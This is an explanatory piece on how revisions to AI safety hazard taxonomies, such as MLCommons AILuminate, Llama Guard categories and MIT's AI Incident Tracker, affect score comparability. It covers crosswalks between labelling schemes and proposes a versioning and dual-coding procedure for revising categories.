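Both versions have a category for nonviolent crimes, but its contents differ. Someone who compared a model's scores on the two could easily mistake changes in the definition and prompts for changes in the model. Outsiders could not make that comparison, because Vidgen and colleagues anonymised the models they tested. They also said that nobody should use version 0.5 to assess safety. That was a sensible way to handle a draft, because it left nobody with a series of scores to keep comparable. MLCommons's list of hazard categories has also varied since then,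 and its 2026 jailbreak benchmark uses 11.

Results can shift even when the list of categories stays the same, as Llama Guard, Meta's family of models for screening prompts and responses, shows. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests versions 3 and 4 on RabakBench, a safety benchmark for the languages of Singapore, and lists the same 13 categories for both. The category names match those in MLCommons's version 0.5, including the separate elections category that AILuminate has since dropped.

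Yet the two versions performed quite differently. Chua and colleagues scored them with F1, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed harms and false alarms. In Tamil, the score rose from 46.8 for version 3 to 73.8 for version 4, but in Chinese it rose only from 53.1 to 54.2. An evaluator who switched to the newer version as a judge would probably see the measured violation rate change much more in Tamil than in Chinese, even if the categories and the chatbot stayed the same.

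MIT's AI Incident Tracker began with ten types of harm based on CSET's taxonomy. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Adding a category can lower the count for an old one, even though an incident can be recorded under several harms. For example, if the language model that rates the incidents used to record child abuse images as a violation of human rights and now records them only under the new child abuse category, the count for human rights will fall.

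Of the three projects, the tracker could most easily measure such effects. A language model does the rating, so MIT could run the 10-category and 13-category versions on every incident in the database and publish the ratios. The same underlying model would have to do both runs, or the ratios would reflect changes in the rater as well as in the categories.

None of the three projects seems to have published dual-coded results. This omission matters less for MLCommons because version 0.5 was a draft, but every later revision of AILuminate will affect grades that companies may already have used.

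### Crosswalks and what they lose

Dual coding requires someone to reread the cases. A crosswalk avoids this by mapping each category of one scheme to a category of another, so a program can convert the old labels. The conversion works only if the old labels contain the information the new scheme needs.

In *Using hospitalization data for injury surveillance in agriculture, forestry and fishing*, Scott, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2021) built a crosswalk to find injured farm, forestry and fishing workers in hospital records. It translates hospitals' ICD codes for external causes into US labour statisticians' scheme for classifying work injuries. Two specialists independently reviewed all 6,810 codes, and the team kept 263 as relevant. The team used the crosswalk to find 9,969 possible cases in 38.4 million records from three states.

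Only 963 of these were definite, and all were agricultural. The other 9,006 were "suspected" because the codes describe the accident but usually not whether the patient was at work. The driver of a special agricultural vehicle is almost certainly a farm worker, but someone "struck by other hoof stock" could be a farmer or a person on a riding holiday. Men made up 84% of the definite cases but only 44% of the suspected agricultural ones. Scott and colleagues attribute this difference to horse-riding accidents, in which women are more often hurt. With 5,849 suspected agricultural cases, the number of farm injuries among these records could be anywhere from 963 to 6,812.

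The crosswalk could not identify the type of event or the source of injury for any of the 1,247 suspected forestry cases or for 87.3% of the 1,910 suspected fishing cases.

Scott and colleagues recovered some information by looking at whole records. They found that 49 single codes and 79 combinations of codes indicated a definite farm injury. AI evaluators could do the same with cases that have several labels. "Privacy" alone may not map to one category in another scheme, but "privacy" with "financial crime" probably indicates identity theft.

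Chua and colleagues needed a crosswalk because they were comparing 13 guardrails, which all had to be scored on RabakBench's six categories. Eleven of them had their own lists to map. Of the other two, one gives only a general verdict of harmful or not, and the other accepts RabakBench's categories as its instructions. Their mapping shows several kinds of loss:

| What happens | Guardrail's category | RabakBench category |
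|---|---|---|
| One category splits | Llama Guard: violent crimes | Physical violence, and illegal misconduct |
| Two categories merge | OpenAI: sexual content, and sexual content about minors | Sexual |
| The meaning shifts | Llama Guard: defamation | Insults |
| No equivalent exists | Llama Guard: privacy, intellectual property, elections, specialized advice | None |

The merger is the most serious of these, because an evaluator with only the converted labels could not tell whether a guardrail had detected sexual content about children or about adults. The defamation mapping is also doubtful, since a false report that a politician took bribes may be defamatory without containing an insult.

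Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision is unavoidable. They mainly report whether a guardrail flagged a text under any mapped category, a measure that depends less on the details of the mapping. But this gives a guardrail full credit for flagging a suicidal message as hate speech, even if the product then shows the user a warning about abuse instead of a crisis line.

Onuoha and colleagues met an even greater variety of schemes. They audited 21 resources for safety in Hausa, Swahili and French and found at least ten labelling schemes that were not equivalent. Some had three levels of hate, some only "offensive" or "not offensive", and one type had 12 hazard categories in a hierarchy. To compare them, the researchers mapped all the labels to six categories, following rules that would suit most crosswalks:

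- They mapped a label by its definition in the source, not by its name.
- If a label covered two categories, they recorded both and flagged the split. One Hausa dataset's "offensive" label, for example, covers both hate speech and harassment.
- They marked labels that fitted nowhere as outside the framework instead of forcing them into the nearest category.
- They kept the original labels so that readers could redo the mapping.

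The last rule is probably the most valuable, because overwriting the old labels makes any mistakes in the crosswalk permanent. Even with these rules, two people might produce different crosswalks. Onuoha and colleagues had one person assess each language's part of a dataset, although the team reviewed the flagged cases together.

Crosswalks help identify which categories are worth comparing. To learn how many cases in one category also fall into the matching one, the evaluator should label a sample under both taxonomies. If a crosswalk maps "harassment" to "insults" but raters put only 60% of harassment cases under "insults", the two labels are not interchangeable, even if their definitions look similar.

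### A revision procedure

A project that expects to revise its taxonomy can prepare for it from the first release.

Every published score should carry version numbers for the codebook, prompts and judge, since a change in any of them can move the result. The codebook's version number could have two parts, the first changing when a revision can move existing cases between categories and the second when a revision only adds examples or corrects wording. Readers would then know that scores under 2.1 and 2.4 are comparable, but that scores under 2.4 and 3.0 need a ratio to be compared.

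Vidgen and colleagues require anyone who publishes MLCommons results to give the version number and to label results from withdrawn versions "obsolete". Researchers may still publish new results from an old version, as long as they report results from the newest version too. This rule could also help with linking, because each such paper would contain scores for the same models on both versions.

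A small set of broad categories should form a stable core that changes only at scheduled revisions, perhaps every two years. Each core category needs its own anchor items. Developers can add finer categories more often, as long as each one fits entirely within one core category, which keeps the core totals the same.

New harms can start as provisional categories. There is a precedent in American death statistics, which use codes for terrorism deaths that are not officially part of WHO's classification, according to the State of Michigan. An evaluator who notices chatbots encouraging users to cut off their friends could create a provisional code within days. Raters would apply it alongside the usual core category, and the evaluator would publish its count separately. After a year, the evaluator would review how often the harm occurs, whether raters agree on the code and whether anyone acts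 on it, then make it a core category, merge it with another or drop it.

The old and new versions of the core should overlap before the revision takes effect. During the overlap, raters code about 1,000 responses under both versions, and the evaluator runs the old and new prompts on the same models. At 30 seconds per judgement, coding the responses twice takes one rater about 17 hours. A judge model can code more responses if people check a sample under each version.

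Keeping one archive of responses and recoding it at every revision lets an evaluator compare the latest version directly with the first. Otherwise, the evaluator has to multiply the ratios from successive revisions, and the ratios' errors accumulate. The ratio in the small-revision example had a standard error of about 3.3%. After four such revisions, the combined ratio would have a standard error of about 6.7%, or a margin of error of roughly 13%, which is enough to hide a real improvement. The archive should also gain some responses from each new generation of models, because old responses contain few examples of new harms.

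The project also needs rules for retiring items and categories. Evaluators can drop an item from the main score once every model from the last two generations passes it, but they should keep a few retired items in use to catch sudden regressions. They should remove leaked items immediately. They should not retire a category just because models have stopped failing it, since a later model may fail it again. If they do retire a category, they should never reuse its code, because someone would eventually combine two unrelated series of results.

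The main reason to revise categories often is that a harm without a category stays out of the results, and a year is a long time to wait in AI. But frequent revision can make it harder to track trends, which requires several comparable measurements. Anderson and colleagues describe new editions of the ICD as costly and disruptive but essential, and diseases change far more slowly than chatbots do.

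Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by adding new categories readily but rarely redefining existing ones. Adding a provisional category takes little effort and leaves the old series intact, while moving the boundary of a core category affects every comparison that uses it. The exception is a rule that clearly produces wrong answers, such as one that records unexplained shootings as accidents. Evaluators should change such a rule as soon as someone has dual-coded a sample, because keeping it would make the results consistent only by repeating the same error.
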